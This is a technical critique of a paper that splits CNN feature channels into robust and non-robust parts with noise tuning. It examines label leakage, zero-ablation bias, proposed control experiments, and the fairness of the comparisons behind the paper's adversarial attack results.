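A channel that passes, and so counts as robust, must also lower the cross-entropy enough to offset its penalty. If the tuning has found the best possible noise levels, resetting the robust channels to σ = σ_z must raise the cross-entropy by at least β times their combined penalty. Otherwise, the reset would lower the total loss, because it removes those penalties.

The table gives the minimum a channel must save to pass, depending on how its variance compares with the largest in the layer.

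| Largest variance ÷ channel's own variance | Penalty at the threshold | Needed saving at β = 0.3 | Needed saving at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.54 | 9.0 |

For comparison, a head that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3 nats. At β = 0.3, reducing that to zero would offset the penalty on ten channels with a tenth of the largest variance. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 usually has 512 channels. At an optimum, the robust part should therefore be small or consist mostly of channels whose variance is close to the maximum. If a run puts hundreds of low-variance channels in the robust part, the tuning probably stopped before it reached an optimum.

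### How noise could lower the loss

Random noise can't help a classifier with a linear head. A linear head computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features, then turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over scattered points is at least its value at their mean.

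To see the effect with two classes, let m be the true class's score minus the other's, so that the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At m = 0 it is 0.69. If noise moves m to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average is 0.81, and with +2 or −2 it is 1.13. Lowering m raises the cross-entropy by more than raising m by the same amount reduces it, and the difference grows with the noise. With a linear head, more noise in a channel therefore never lowers the average loss, and no channel can pass at a stationary point for any β above zero.

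Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the effect for heads that are not linear. They studied networks that receive Gaussian noise in their layers during training and averaged the loss over the noise. For each noisy layer, the average cross-entropy changes by

½ σ² · Tr( Jᵀ H J ) + remainder

J contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the layer's activations, and H describes how the loss curves as the scores change. For cross-entropy, the first term is never negative, so it can't lower the loss. Any reduction has to come from the remainder, which includes the curvature of the head itself.

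Camuto and colleagues also measured the two terms in six-layer networks with random starting weights. The first term was larger than the remainder for every batch of images and every noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger during the first 100 training steps. This suggests that noise usually hurts, but these networks had barely been trained and had noise in every layer, so the measurements don't show how large the remainder is for one channel of a trained classifier.

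### Rectification after the noise

Rectification, the most obvious source of curvature in the head, replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Convolutional networks usually apply it after each convolution. If noise enters before this step, rectification cuts off much of the downward noise but lets the upward noise through, so the channel's average output rises.

Suppose the activations of channel 1 from the worked example follow a bell curve centered on zero, with variance 0.04. After rectification, their average is 0.08. Adding noise with σ² = 0.60 raises the variance to 0.64 and the average after rectification to 0.32. The rest of the head now receives four times as much activation from this channel on average, although the noise contains no information about the picture.

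Extra noise lowers the loss if activity in this channel counts toward the true label, and raises it if that activity counts toward another label. In a head that only rectifies, averages over the grid and takes weighted sums, the channels that pass are therefore ones whose weights favour the label that the researcher supplied. This would be label leakage. It would also explain why the robust part classifies clean images more accurately than the undivided network does, since the mask would have removed channels that count toward other labels.

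In a deeper head, with more layers after the rectification, noise can also help by weakening a channel's support for a wrong class. In either case, the algorithm finds the benefit by checking against the correct label. A simple test for leakage in Algorithm 1 would be to give it a wrong label and see whether the resulting "robust" part predicts that label.

All this depends on whether the noise enters before or after the rectification at the last convolutional layer, which Kim and colleagues don't specify. In the usual form of WRN-28-10, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the final rectification, so the head would be linear if the noise entered after that point. By Jensen's inequality, no channel could then count as robust at a stationary point. The robust part would contain only zeros, and the head would give every picture the same label. But Kim and colleagues report very high accuracy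 for the robust part of this network, so either the noise enters before the rectification or the tuning stops away from a stationary point.

The penalty also suggests that the noise is added before rectification. After rectification, a channel that doesn't respond to the picture is zero everywhere, so its variance is zero and ln(σ²/σ_z²) is infinite. Before rectification, a channel's activations are rarely all equal, so its variance is rarely zero.

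### The Taylor argument

Kim and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the non-robust channels should be the source of a network's weakness. Write σ_r for the noise levels with the non-robust channels set to zero, and σ_nr for the noise levels with the robust channels set to zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at a nearby point, gives

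head( Z + σ·ε ) ≈ head( Z + σ_r·ε ) + Δ

Here Δ is the slope of the head's output with respect to the non-robust channels, multiplied by the noise in those channels. They argue that noise in the robust channels doesn't damage the prediction, so the output stays correct as long as σ_nr is small. As σ_nr grows, so does Δ, and the output moves away from the robust prediction. They conclude that this shows theoretically how non-robust channels affect the network's robustness, and later use the argument to motivate an attack.

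For small σ_nr, the expansion is valid for any division of the channels. For example, the odd-numbered channels could form one group and the even-numbered channels the other. If the noise in the even-numbered channels is small, the output stays close to what the odd-numbered channels alone would give, and if that noise grows, the output can drift away. Kim and colleagues' formula also remains true if the words "robust" and "non-robust" are swapped. Their argument distinguishes the two parts by assuming that noise in the robust channels does no harm, which the expansion doesn't prove.

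The noise in the non-robust channels isn't reliably small either. The threshold only ensures that the noise doesn't exceed the largest channel variance. In the worked example, the non-robust channels have noise levels of 0.26 and 0.50, while their activations have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.50. A first-order approximation is doubtful when the noise is as large as the spread of the activations.

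A further difficulty is that the first-order term averages to zero however large σ_nr is, because Gaussian noise is as likely to be positive as negative. Camuto and colleagues therefore drop the odd-order terms from their expansion, and the average effect they find begins with the second-order term. Δ can still be large for a single draw of noise. An attacker would use the slope to choose the most damaging direction, but the expansion includes neither an attack nor a limit on how far a change to the picture can move each channel.

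In a later paper, *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, the same researchers (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) argue that earlier explanations of adversarial examples rely on associations between the examples and their labels. These associations can mislead when an unknown factor influences both, and the researchers list non-robust features among the possible factors. Their new method starts with the difference between a layer's features for an attacked picture and for the clean original, so it captures the attack's effect on them. It still uses the true label to decide which features count as causal. Their warning about associations also applies to Algorithm 1, because a mask tuned on a single label records which channels are associated with that label under noise.

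### What happens as β changes

Kim and colleagues repeated the division on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different values of β. As β rose, the number of robust channels fell steadily and the number of non-robust channels grew. The accuracy of the robust part rose at first, then fell beyond some value of β, while the accuracy of the non-robust part kept rising. In some networks, the non-robust part became more accurate than the robust part beyond β = 5.

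They attribute this to information flow. A suitable β filters out the robust channels, but a β that is too large puts too much weight on compression and no longer separates the channels properly. Some robust channels are then grouped with the non-robust ones, which raises the accuracy of the non-robust features.

The penalty alone explains the same pattern, without reference to robustness. A larger β holds every σ² closer to its σ_z², which is never above T, so fewer channels can pass. In the table of needed savings, a channel with a tenth of the largest variance has to save 0.21 nats at β = 0.3 and 3.5 nats at β = 5. In the limit of large β, no channel passes. The non-robust part is then the complete feature map, with the accuracy of the undivided network, and the robust part is all zeros, which yields the same label for every picture. Any network that performs better than a constant guess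 must therefore show a reversal at some β.

The initial rise in the robust part's accuracy also fits this account. When β is small, even channels that reduce the loss only slightly pass. As β increases, only those with a larger effect in favour of the true label remain, until too few are left to support a prediction. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracies alone can't confirm it, because Kim and colleagues' explanation predicts the same rise.

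At β = 0 there is no penalty, so a channel that the head doesn't use stays at its starting value of σ² = 0.48. It counts as robust if the largest channel variance is below 0.48, and as non-robust otherwise. Its classification would therefore depend on the choice of s = 0 as a starting point.

### Failure on networks with standard training

All of the above concerns adversarially trained networks. In Appendix F, Kim and colleagues apply the same procedure to networks with standard training and report that it can't separate the features accurately. The non-robust part is more accurate than the robust part, the opposite of what they find after adversarial training. The networks with standard training also have far fewer robust channels than non-robust ones.

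Their explanation is that standard training uses anything predictive. Non-robust features are then highly predictive as well as brittle, and they dominate classification, so predictive power is a poor criterion for telling the two kinds apart. They therefore use adversarially trained networks, which have already learned to rely on robust features.

This explanation undermines the method, because it implies that the procedure sorts channels by how well they predict rather than by how well they withstand an attack. In an adversarially trained network, the channels that predict well may also be robust, because the training has discouraged features that predict well but break easily. In a standard network, where a researcher would most want to separate robust channels from non-robust ones, the procedure would need other information about robustness, which it doesn't have.

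One could also read the result as a success. If a standard network relies mainly on non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest, a correct division should produce a large, accurate non-robust part and a small, less accurate robust part. Kim and colleagues found this but called it a failure. To tell which reading is right, one would have to attack the standard network and check whether the few channels in its robust part withstand the attack better than the rest, because accuracy on clean images can't distinguish the two readings.

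A third possible explanation is that the number of robust channels may reflect the network's confidence, since a channel passes only if it reduces the cross-entropy by enough. Networks with standard training tend to be very confident. If the head gives the true label a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy is only 0.01 nats, and if it stays that low under moderate noise, a channel can reduce it by only about 0.01 nats. At β = 0.3, even a channel with half the largest variance would need to reduce it by 0.03 nats. At a probability of 0.6, which is more typical of a less confident network, the cross-entropy is 0.51 nats, and several channels could pass. Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than those with standard training. One could test this explanation by comparing how many channels pass for high-confidence and low-confidence images within a single network.

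## How well each part predicts, and what happens when each is attacked

Kim and colleagues test their split by measuring how often the head predicts the true label from each part alone. For each test image, they fit the masks using the clean image and its true label. They then attack the image and apply the same masks to the attacked version's features at the last convolutional layer. If the masks separate robust channels from non-robust ones, the attack should reduce accuracy only slightly for the robust part and much more for the non-robust part.

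The 2021 experiments test the adversarially trained networks with three attacks: FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner (CW). FGSM, the single-step attack described earlier, and PGD can change each pixel value by at most 0.03. CW searches for a change with a small L2 norm that makes a wrong class score higher than the true one. All three attacks target the undivided network.

### Accuracy before and after an attack

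The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly, first on clean images and then under PGD.

| Network and data | Undivided network | Robust part | Non-robust part |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.73 → 44.71 | 99.87 → 99.38 | 34.82 → 20.64 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 82.56 → 51.63 | 98.66 → 96.61 | 44.67 → 29.44 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90.35 → 48.92 | 99.76 → 97.91 | 57.09 → 32.18 |
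| WRN-28-10, SVHN | 93.53 → 61.09 | 99.44 → 96.33 | 70.43 → 45.79 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 33.98 → 16.13 | 83.11 → 77.59 | 7.50 → 4.69 |
| WRN-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 43.13 → 18.84 | 96.35 → 90.37 | 6.07 → 2.83 |

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the PGD attack lowers the undivided network's accuracy by 35 percentage points and the robust part's by only half a point. Kim and colleagues conclude that the robust part withstands attack, and they take the steep fall in the non-robust part's accuracy as confirmation that it is brittle.

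Under PGD, the non-robust part is hardly more fragile than the undivided network it came from. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16's non-robust part keeps 59% of its clean accuracy, and the undivided network keeps 56%. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so comparing only the accuracy above that level is fairer. By that measure, the non-robust part keeps 43% and the undivided network 50%. For WRN-28-10, the figures are 56% and 57%. The difference is larger under CW, which reduces VGG-16's non-robust part to 13.66% accuracy, or 39% of its clean accuracy, while the undivided network keeps 51%.

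CW is the most damaging of the three attacks on the undivided network in all six rows, but in five of them the robust part is more accurate under CW than under PGD. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the robust part scores 99.85% under CW, almost the same as on clean images. Kim and colleagues set CW's confidence parameter to zero, although they cite this result as resistance to a "high-confidence" attack. At that setting, once the wrong class leads, increasing its lead does not improve the attack's objective. When the lead is small, removing a few channels that favour the wrong class can be enough to restore the right answer.

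None of these attacks targets the robust part. A perturbation chosen to fool all the channels together may be far from the worst one for a subset of them. An attacker who knew the mask could hold it fixed and look for a perturbation that makes the head fail on the masked features alone. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper bounds on the robust part's accuracy under a direct attack.

### How a part can beat the whole

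The robust part is also far more accurate than the undivided network on clean images, which is surprising because it contains nothing that the undivided network lacks. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 misclassifies 20.27% of clean images and its robust part misclassifies 0.13%, so for at least 99% of the images that the network gets wrong, the procedure found a set of channels that gives the right answer. On Tiny-ImageNet, the robust part is more accurate by about 50 points.

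Some of this could be because non-robust channels push the prediction towards a wrong class even without an attack, so that removing them helps. This is the natural reading of the result on Kim and colleagues' account. But the procedure identifies these misleading channels with the help of the true label, which a classifier in use doesn't have. If they could be identified from the picture alone, the same masks would be a very strong defence, giving a CIFAR-10 classifier about 99% accuracy under PGD.

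The other explanation is label leakage. A mask over 512 channels can easily encode one of ten classes, and it can improve the head's predictions even if the head doesn't decode it.

In an extreme example, a layer has ten channels, one for each class. Each channel has an activation of 1 for every picture and adds it to the score of its own class. The features are the same for all pictures, so they carry no information. All ten scores are tied, and the network guesses correctly 10% of the time. If a mask then keeps only the channel of the true class, accuracy rises to 100%.

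Suppose an attacker can raise any one channel to 1.5. The undivided network then always predicts the class the attacker chooses, so its accuracy falls to zero. The part with only the true class's channel is still right every time, because the mask has removed the channel the attacker raised. The part with the other nine channels always predicts the attacker's class. The example therefore reproduces a robust part that beats the whole network and withstands attack, and a non-robust part that follows the attacker. Yet none of the channels is robust or even useful, because a constant channel has no correlation with the label.

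Unlike the channels in the example, real channels carry information, and Kim and colleagues' non-robust part predicts the true label well above chance, whereas the example's never does. The example shows only that the pattern in the accuracies can arise without any robust features. It is relevant to their algorithm because the tuning also uses the true label to select channels.

### Evidence from explanation methods

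Researchers who explain classifiers' predictions have met the same problem. An explanation is often a subset of the input, such as the most important pixels or words, and a common test is how well a model predicts from that subset alone. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that if a method uses the true label to choose the subset, the subset can predict the label better than the full input does. They also proved that this can't happen on average if the choice depends only on the input.

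They illustrate the effect with a hospital discharge summary containing the phrase "denies chest pain". The full text might imply a 55% chance of readmission, and dropping "denies" could raise this to 80%, even though the remaining words all come from the summary. If the patient was in fact readmitted, a method with access to that outcome can improve its prediction by dropping the word.

Jethani and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using seven methods that select features for a given class on heart traces, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries. An ordinary classifier may behave strangely when much of its input is missing, so they scored the subsets with a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs. On all three datasets, many of the methods that received the true label did better with a subset of the features than with the full set. A smaller comparison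 on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

Two comparable methods that don't use the label generally scored no higher than the full input. Each scored slightly higher on one dataset, which the theory rules out for an ideal scoring model, so Jethani and colleagues use this excess to estimate the scoring model's error. The methods that used the label had a larger excess, and the researchers conclude that leakage caused most of it.

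The theorem doesn't apply exactly to Kim and colleagues' results, because it compares the log-probabilities that an ideal predictor would give to the right label, while they report the accuracy of an existing head. Removing channels without knowing the label can improve an imperfect head, so beating the undivided network doesn't by itself prove leakage. But the gap here is very large. Schulz and colleagues' attribution experiments used similar tuning, though with a different network and form of noise, and almost all of the accuracy gain disappeared when a network predicted the masks without the label.

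Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a formula for the part that the mask plays. Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the input after masking, with some filler in place of the removed values. Then

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a model can get from the masked input. I(C;x′|M) is the information in the remaining values, which researchers want to measure. I(C;M) is the information in the choice of mask, and I(C;M|x′) is the part of that information that can't be recovered from the masked input.

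Suppose two classes are equally common, the class can always be determined from the mask, and the remaining values are uninformative. With a filler that marks the removed positions, the three terms on the right are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the masked input carries one bit about the class, all of it from the mask. With a filler that hides which positions are missing, the terms become 0, 1 and 1 bits, and the masked input carries no information about the class. Setting channels to zero usually marks them clearly, because a channel's values are rarely all zero before rectification.

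The formula describes what the best possible classifier could extract, but Kim and colleagues' head never learned to extract information from masks. A mask can still help the head by removing the channels that favour wrong classes. The formula therefore shows that leakage is possible, but measuring how much occurred requires experiments.

### Controls that would decide the matter

Several inexpensive changes to the experiment would help separate leakage from robustness. The percentages here refer to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

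| Change to the experiment | Expected result if the label leaks | Expected result if the channels are robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the mask to a random wrong label | The robust part gives the wrong label | Few channels pass, or the part still gives the true label |
| Fit the mask to the network's own prediction for the clean picture | Clean accuracy falls to about 79.7% | Clean accuracy stays well above 79.7% |
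| Choose one mask on training pictures and use it for every test picture | Accuracy under attack falls about as far as the undivided network's | Accuracy under attack falls much less |
| Keep the channels whose weights in the head favour the true label, with no noise tuning | Accuracy is about as high as with the tuned masks | The tuned masks do clearly better, especially under attack |

The wrong-label test suggested earlier is the most direct check. If the head predicts "truck" from the "robust" channels of a frog photograph, then the high accuracy of the original robust part is little evidence about what is in the photograph.

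Using the network's own prediction removes the true label, but the masks still have another advantage. Kim and colleagues fit them to clean pictures and then use them on attacked ones, so the masks carry over information from before the attack. If a mask always restored the clean prediction, accuracy would be 79.7% with or without an attack, which would look like excellent robustness. Removing this advantage would require fitting the mask to the attacked picture and to the label the network gives that picture. Jethani and colleagues also caution that a mask for the predicted class can make that class look more certain than it is, even though it doesn't leak the true label on average.

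Using a single mask for all pictures removes both advantages. It also most closely matches the definition of a robust feature, which concerns a correlation over a whole dataset. One could build this mask by averaging each channel's tuned noise level over the training pictures and keeping the channels with the highest averages. A good result would be strong evidence that those channels are robust, but a poor result would be harder to interpret, because a channel that responds to frogs might be robust for pictures of frogs and irrelevant to all others. A random mask that keeps the same number of channels would be a useful comparison.

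The last row of the table relies on the fact that many convolutional networks feed each channel's average activation directly into a final weighted sum. *CIFS* (Yan et al., 2021) uses the weights for a class to measure each channel's relevance to that class. If looking up these weights for the true label is enough to reach 99% accuracy, without adding noise or checking for robustness, then the noise tuning isn't needed to explain the result.

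One could also train a small classifier on the masks alone and measure how well it predicts the true label on new pictures. This would estimate the mask information in Rong and colleagues' formula. A score close to chance would make leakage unlikely, but a high score wouldn't prove that the robust part's accuracy comes from leakage, since different classes may have different robust channels.

Passing a leakage test doesn't rule out leakage either. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that a feature-selecting network can encode its prediction in its choice of features, and proposed detecting this with an evaluator trained on random subsets. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) then built explanations that deliberately encode the label and still pass. On film reviews, subsets of only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 83.7% with that evaluator, above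 the cutoff below which encoding is suspected. A wrong-label test avoids this problem because the experimenter knows which label was used to make the mask.

### What the zeros do to the head

When the head receives one part, zeros replace the other. Accuracy can therefore drop both because information is missing and because the head reacts to unusual input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the remaining values.

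The experiment measured the difference in GPT-2-small, a language model, on sentences where it must supply the right person's name. It replaced individual components with zero, their average value, or the constant that did the least damage. All these constants delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. Most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero therefore came from spoofing.

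*The Hydra Effect* (2023) says that setting activations to zero usually takes a network outside its normal range unless it was trained with layers randomly switched off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros as a check.

The results for language models may not apply to image networks. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. This may be because rectified channels are often zero anyway, so the later layers have learned to handle zeros. If so, the damage in Kim and colleagues' experiments would depend on whether they apply the mask before or after rectification, and on whether any layers in between turn zeros into other values.

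Setting removed channels to zero can favour some classes over others, even in a simple linear head. Suppose the removed channels usually contribute 3 points to the score for "frog" and 1 point to the score for "deer". Setting them to zero lowers the "frog" score by 2 points relative to "deer" in every picture. Replacing each channel with its average over the training data would keep these usual contributions and remove only the variation between pictures.

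Similar biases occur when researchers blank out parts of an image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows an example in which convolutional networks predict the wrong class whichever small region is covered. The networks appear to respond to the pattern of missing pixels instead of the visible content. In medical images, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that covering unimportant regions shifts predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour is still visible. Both papers study missing pixels, but one can check for the same bias in channels by counting how often each part predicts each class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images for each of its ten classes, so if the non-robust part predicts "frog" for 40% of all test images, the zeroed channels are a likely cause.

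A bias of this kind could partly explain the non-robust part's low accuracy, so its 34.82% on CIFAR-10 may underestimate how much information those channels carry about the label. A bias that is the same for every picture can't explain the robust part's 99.87%, because it can't favour each picture's own label. But if the mask depends on the label, choosing which channels to set to zero also means choosing which classes to favour, and this leakage could help explain the high accuracy.

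In the example with ten constant channels, replacing missing channels with their averages would remove the leakage completely, because each would get back its usual value of 1 and the scores would be tied again whatever the mask. With real channels, the replacement would only reduce the leakage. A mask that uses the true label could still keep the channels that happen to favour that label in this picture and replace the rest with more neutral values.

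### The non-robust part and the attacked label

Kim and colleagues also test what the non-robust part predicts after a successful attack. They fit new masks to the attacked pictures, keep only the pictures that the undivided network now gets wrong, and count how often the non-robust part gives the same wrong label, called the attacked label. The table shows the percentages for VGG-16 and WRN-28-10.

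| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.8 / 94.4 | 94.9 / 96.1 | 63.4 / 60.8 |
| PGD | 93.4 / 95.1 | 96.2 / 96.4 | 65.8 / 63.6 |
| CW | 93.7 / 94.4 | 95.8 / 97.7 | 55.7 / 56.8 |

They take this close agreement as evidence that non-robust features are the primary cause of adversarial examples. However, much of the agreement follows from how the two parts add up.

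Consider a head that only rectifies each channel, averages it over the grid and takes a weighted sum. Each channel belongs to exactly one part, so each class score is the sum of a contribution r from the robust part and a contribution n from the non-robust part. (Each class also has a constant, which the argument leaves out.) Let y be the true label and a the attacked label. If the undivided network predicts a, then

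r_a + n_a > r_y + n_y

If the robust part alone predicts the true label, then r_y > r_a. Rearranging the first inequality gives

n_a − n_y > r_y − r_a > 0

So whenever the robust part gives the true label for a picture that the undivided network gets wrong, the non-robust part must favour the attacked label over the true one. This holds for any division of the channels in which one part gives the true label, even a division found by trial and error, because the argument doesn't rely on robustness, noise or an attack.

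Suppose that the network gives an attacked picture of a deer scores of 4 for "deer", 5 for "frog" and 2 for "bird", and that the robust part contributes 3, 1 and 0.5 of these. The non-robust part contributes the remaining 1, 4 and 1.5, so it predicts "frog", the label produced by the attack. Its score for "deer" is low because most of the network's score for "deer" comes from the robust part.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the attacked label also scores higher than every other class. If the robust part had contributed 3, 2.9 and −1, the remainder would be 1, 2.1 and 3, and the non-robust part would predict "bird". CIFAR-10 and SVHN have eight classes besides the true and attacked labels, while Tiny-ImageNet has 198. With more classes, it is more likely that one of them scores highest, which fits the lower agreement on Tiny-ImageNet. The measured percentages therefore depend partly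 on how the network behaves, not just on the arithmetic. If the network's head has more layers after the weighted sum, the scores no longer add up exactly and the argument is only approximate.

The accuracies on clean pictures fit the same explanation. Without the robust channels, VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 79.73% to 34.82%, so more than half of its correct predictions change, compared with fewer than 7% of the wrong predictions in the PGD experiment. We would expect this if the robust channels support the true label, because removing them would weaken correct predictions but make wrong ones less likely to change.

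Another problem is that Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the attacked picture gets a wrong label, even if the network already misclassified the clean picture. VGG-16 gets 20.27% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong when they are clean and 55.29% wrong under PGD. If the attack rarely corrects a mistake, about 37% of the successful attacks are on pictures the network already got wrong. On Tiny-ImageNet the figure is about 79%, so the agreement there is mostly measured on pictures the network misclassified without the attack, although the attack may have changed which wrong label it gives.

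A better experiment would include only pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack. It would also compare the noise-based masks with random ones. For each attacked picture, one could draw random masks until one gives the true label, then check how often the remaining channels give the attacked label. If they also did so in about 93% of cases, the agreement would be no evidence that the noise levels identify fragile channels. A much lower rate would mean that splitting channels by noise level captures something that random selection misses.

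### An attack through either part

Kim and colleagues also use the division to design an attack, called the non-robust feature attack. It starts from the CW objective, which balances the size of the perturbation against the true class's lead. They add a term that rewards making this objective more sensitive to the non-robust channels, measured by the length of its gradient with respect to them. The Taylor argument discussed earlier motivates this term. An attacker can't set the tuned noise levels directly, so the attack is designed to increase the slope of the head's output instead.

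Label leakage isn't a concern here, since attackers normally know the true label. Kim and colleagues also tested versions that increase the gradients of the robust channels or reduce the gradients of either part. The table gives the accuracy of the undivided network in each case.

| Network and data | Clean | PGD | CW | Non-robust gradients larger | Robust gradients larger | Non-robust gradients smaller | Robust gradients smaller |
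|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.7 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 35.9 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 82.6 | 51.6 | 45.5 | 17.1 | 28.9 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90.4 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| WRN-28-10, SVHN | 93.5 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 88.0 | 93.4 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 34.0 | 16.1 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 26.1 | 29.0 |
| WRN-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 43.1 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 15.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

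They repeated the experiment on networks trained with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training, which makes 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method. In all 18, the attack with larger non-robust gradients reduced accuracy more than the other versions or any of the six standard attacks.

But the version with larger *robust* gradients also beats all six standard attacks in 17 of the 18 cases. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy to 35.9%, compared with 40.3% for CW. An attacker can therefore exploit both groups of channels. For WRN-28-10 on SVHN, the two versions differ by only about two points, and each lowers accuracy by at least 25 points more than CW does. Most of the improvement there comes from rewarding larger gradients, regardless of which channels they belong to.

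The remaining advantage of the non-robust channels may be due to group size. The gradient's length usually increases with the number of channels it covers, so the larger group provides a larger reward. Running the attack on random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the difference comes from size.

The results with smaller gradients fit poorly with Kim and colleagues' account. If attacks worked mainly through non-robust channels, making the head less sensitive to those channels should weaken an attack the most. In 17 of the 18 combinations, however, shrinking the *robust* gradients weakened the attack more. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 kept 74.6% accuracy with smaller robust gradients and 67.5% with smaller non-robust gradients. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the stability of the robust channels, but it could equally mean that the attack depended on those channels.

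It is also unclear how the reward works. If the head only averages and takes weighted sums, the gradient of the difference between two class scores depends on the weights for those classes, not the picture, so the reward could affect only which wrong class the attack targets. If the head has further non-linear steps, the reward could also move the picture to a region where the head is more sensitive.

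### Unequal perturbation limits

The new attack is compared with most of the standard attacks under a different limit. FGSM, PGD and several others have an L∞ limit of 0.03, while CW and the new attack use what Kim and colleagues describe as an L2 distance of 0.01. They don't define this number precisely, and the comparison depends greatly on what it means.

If the limit of 0.01 applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation, no pixel value can change by more than 0.01. The new attack could then change a picture far less than PGD can, and it would be very surprising for it to cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 79.7% to 27.4%. If the limit applies to the average squared change over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the perturbation can have a total length of √(0.01 × 3,072), or about 5.5. PGD's L∞ limit permits a length of only about 1.7, so the new attack's perturbations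 could be more than three times as long.

CW is the fairest comparison because Kim and colleagues gave both attacks the same settings. The new attack lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.9 points more than CW does for VGG-16, and by 28.4 points more for WRN-28-10. But the same settings don't guarantee perturbations of the same size. Both attacks penalize large changes in their objectives, and the extra reward in the new attack's objective could lead it to make larger ones. The average perturbation size for each attack, or accuracy at several fixed size limits, would show whether larger perturbations explain the difference.

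The AutoAttack figures also need some caution. AutoAttack is a set of attacks, and a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them. The set normally includes FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under FAB with the same settings. Yet it is higher in 14 of the 18 combinations, for example 42.0% against 40.9% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues may have used only part of AutoAttack, or different settings for the two, so the margin over AutoAttack is hard to judge.

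### Later work

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments, or repeated them with wrong labels or a fixed mask. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023), by a different team at the same institute, also separates robust from non-robust activations, but uses a different method and is meant as a defence. The team argues that the activations that cause errors still contain cues to the right class, and that adjusting them works better than switching them off. This agrees with the finding that the non-robust part predicts well above chance, but it doesn't test whether the robust part stays accurate without the true label.

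## What the two parts look like

Kim and colleagues turn both parts back into images to see which visual patterns the channels respond to, since accuracy only measures how well each part predicts a label. They report that people can recognise the content of both, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible.

### Making an image from channels

Feature visualisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the picture instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the usual version. The computer starts from random noise, measures how strongly a chosen channel responds, and uses the gradient to work out how changing each pixel would strengthen the response. It adjusts the pixels a little in that direction and repeats. In symbols, the result is

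X′ = argmax over X of a(X)

where a(X) is the channel's activation for the image X.

Without further constraints, optimising an image to excite a channel mostly produces noise and fine patterns that look meaningless but still excite the channel. Olah and colleagues suspect these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. To get legible images, researchers add regularisers, which are constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. A frequency penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, though it also suppresses genuine edges. Another common regulariser randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so a pattern survives only if it doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Kim and colleagues use both kinds.

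### From deer to frog

For each picture, Kim and colleagues visualise the complete feature map, the robust part and the non-robust part, before and after an attack. They fit new masks to the attacked pictures. In one CIFAR-10 example, attacks make the network classify a deer as a frog. The complete feature map shows a deer before the attack and a frog afterwards, while the robust part shows a deer both times and the non-robust part shows a frog. For a Tiny-ImageNet photograph of a sulfur butterfly, the robust part shows the butterfly and the non-robust part shows a cauliflower.

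The class name printed under each image is the head's prediction from that part, not a person's judgement of the image. Readers are likely to see a frog in an ambiguous shape if the word "frog" is printed under it.

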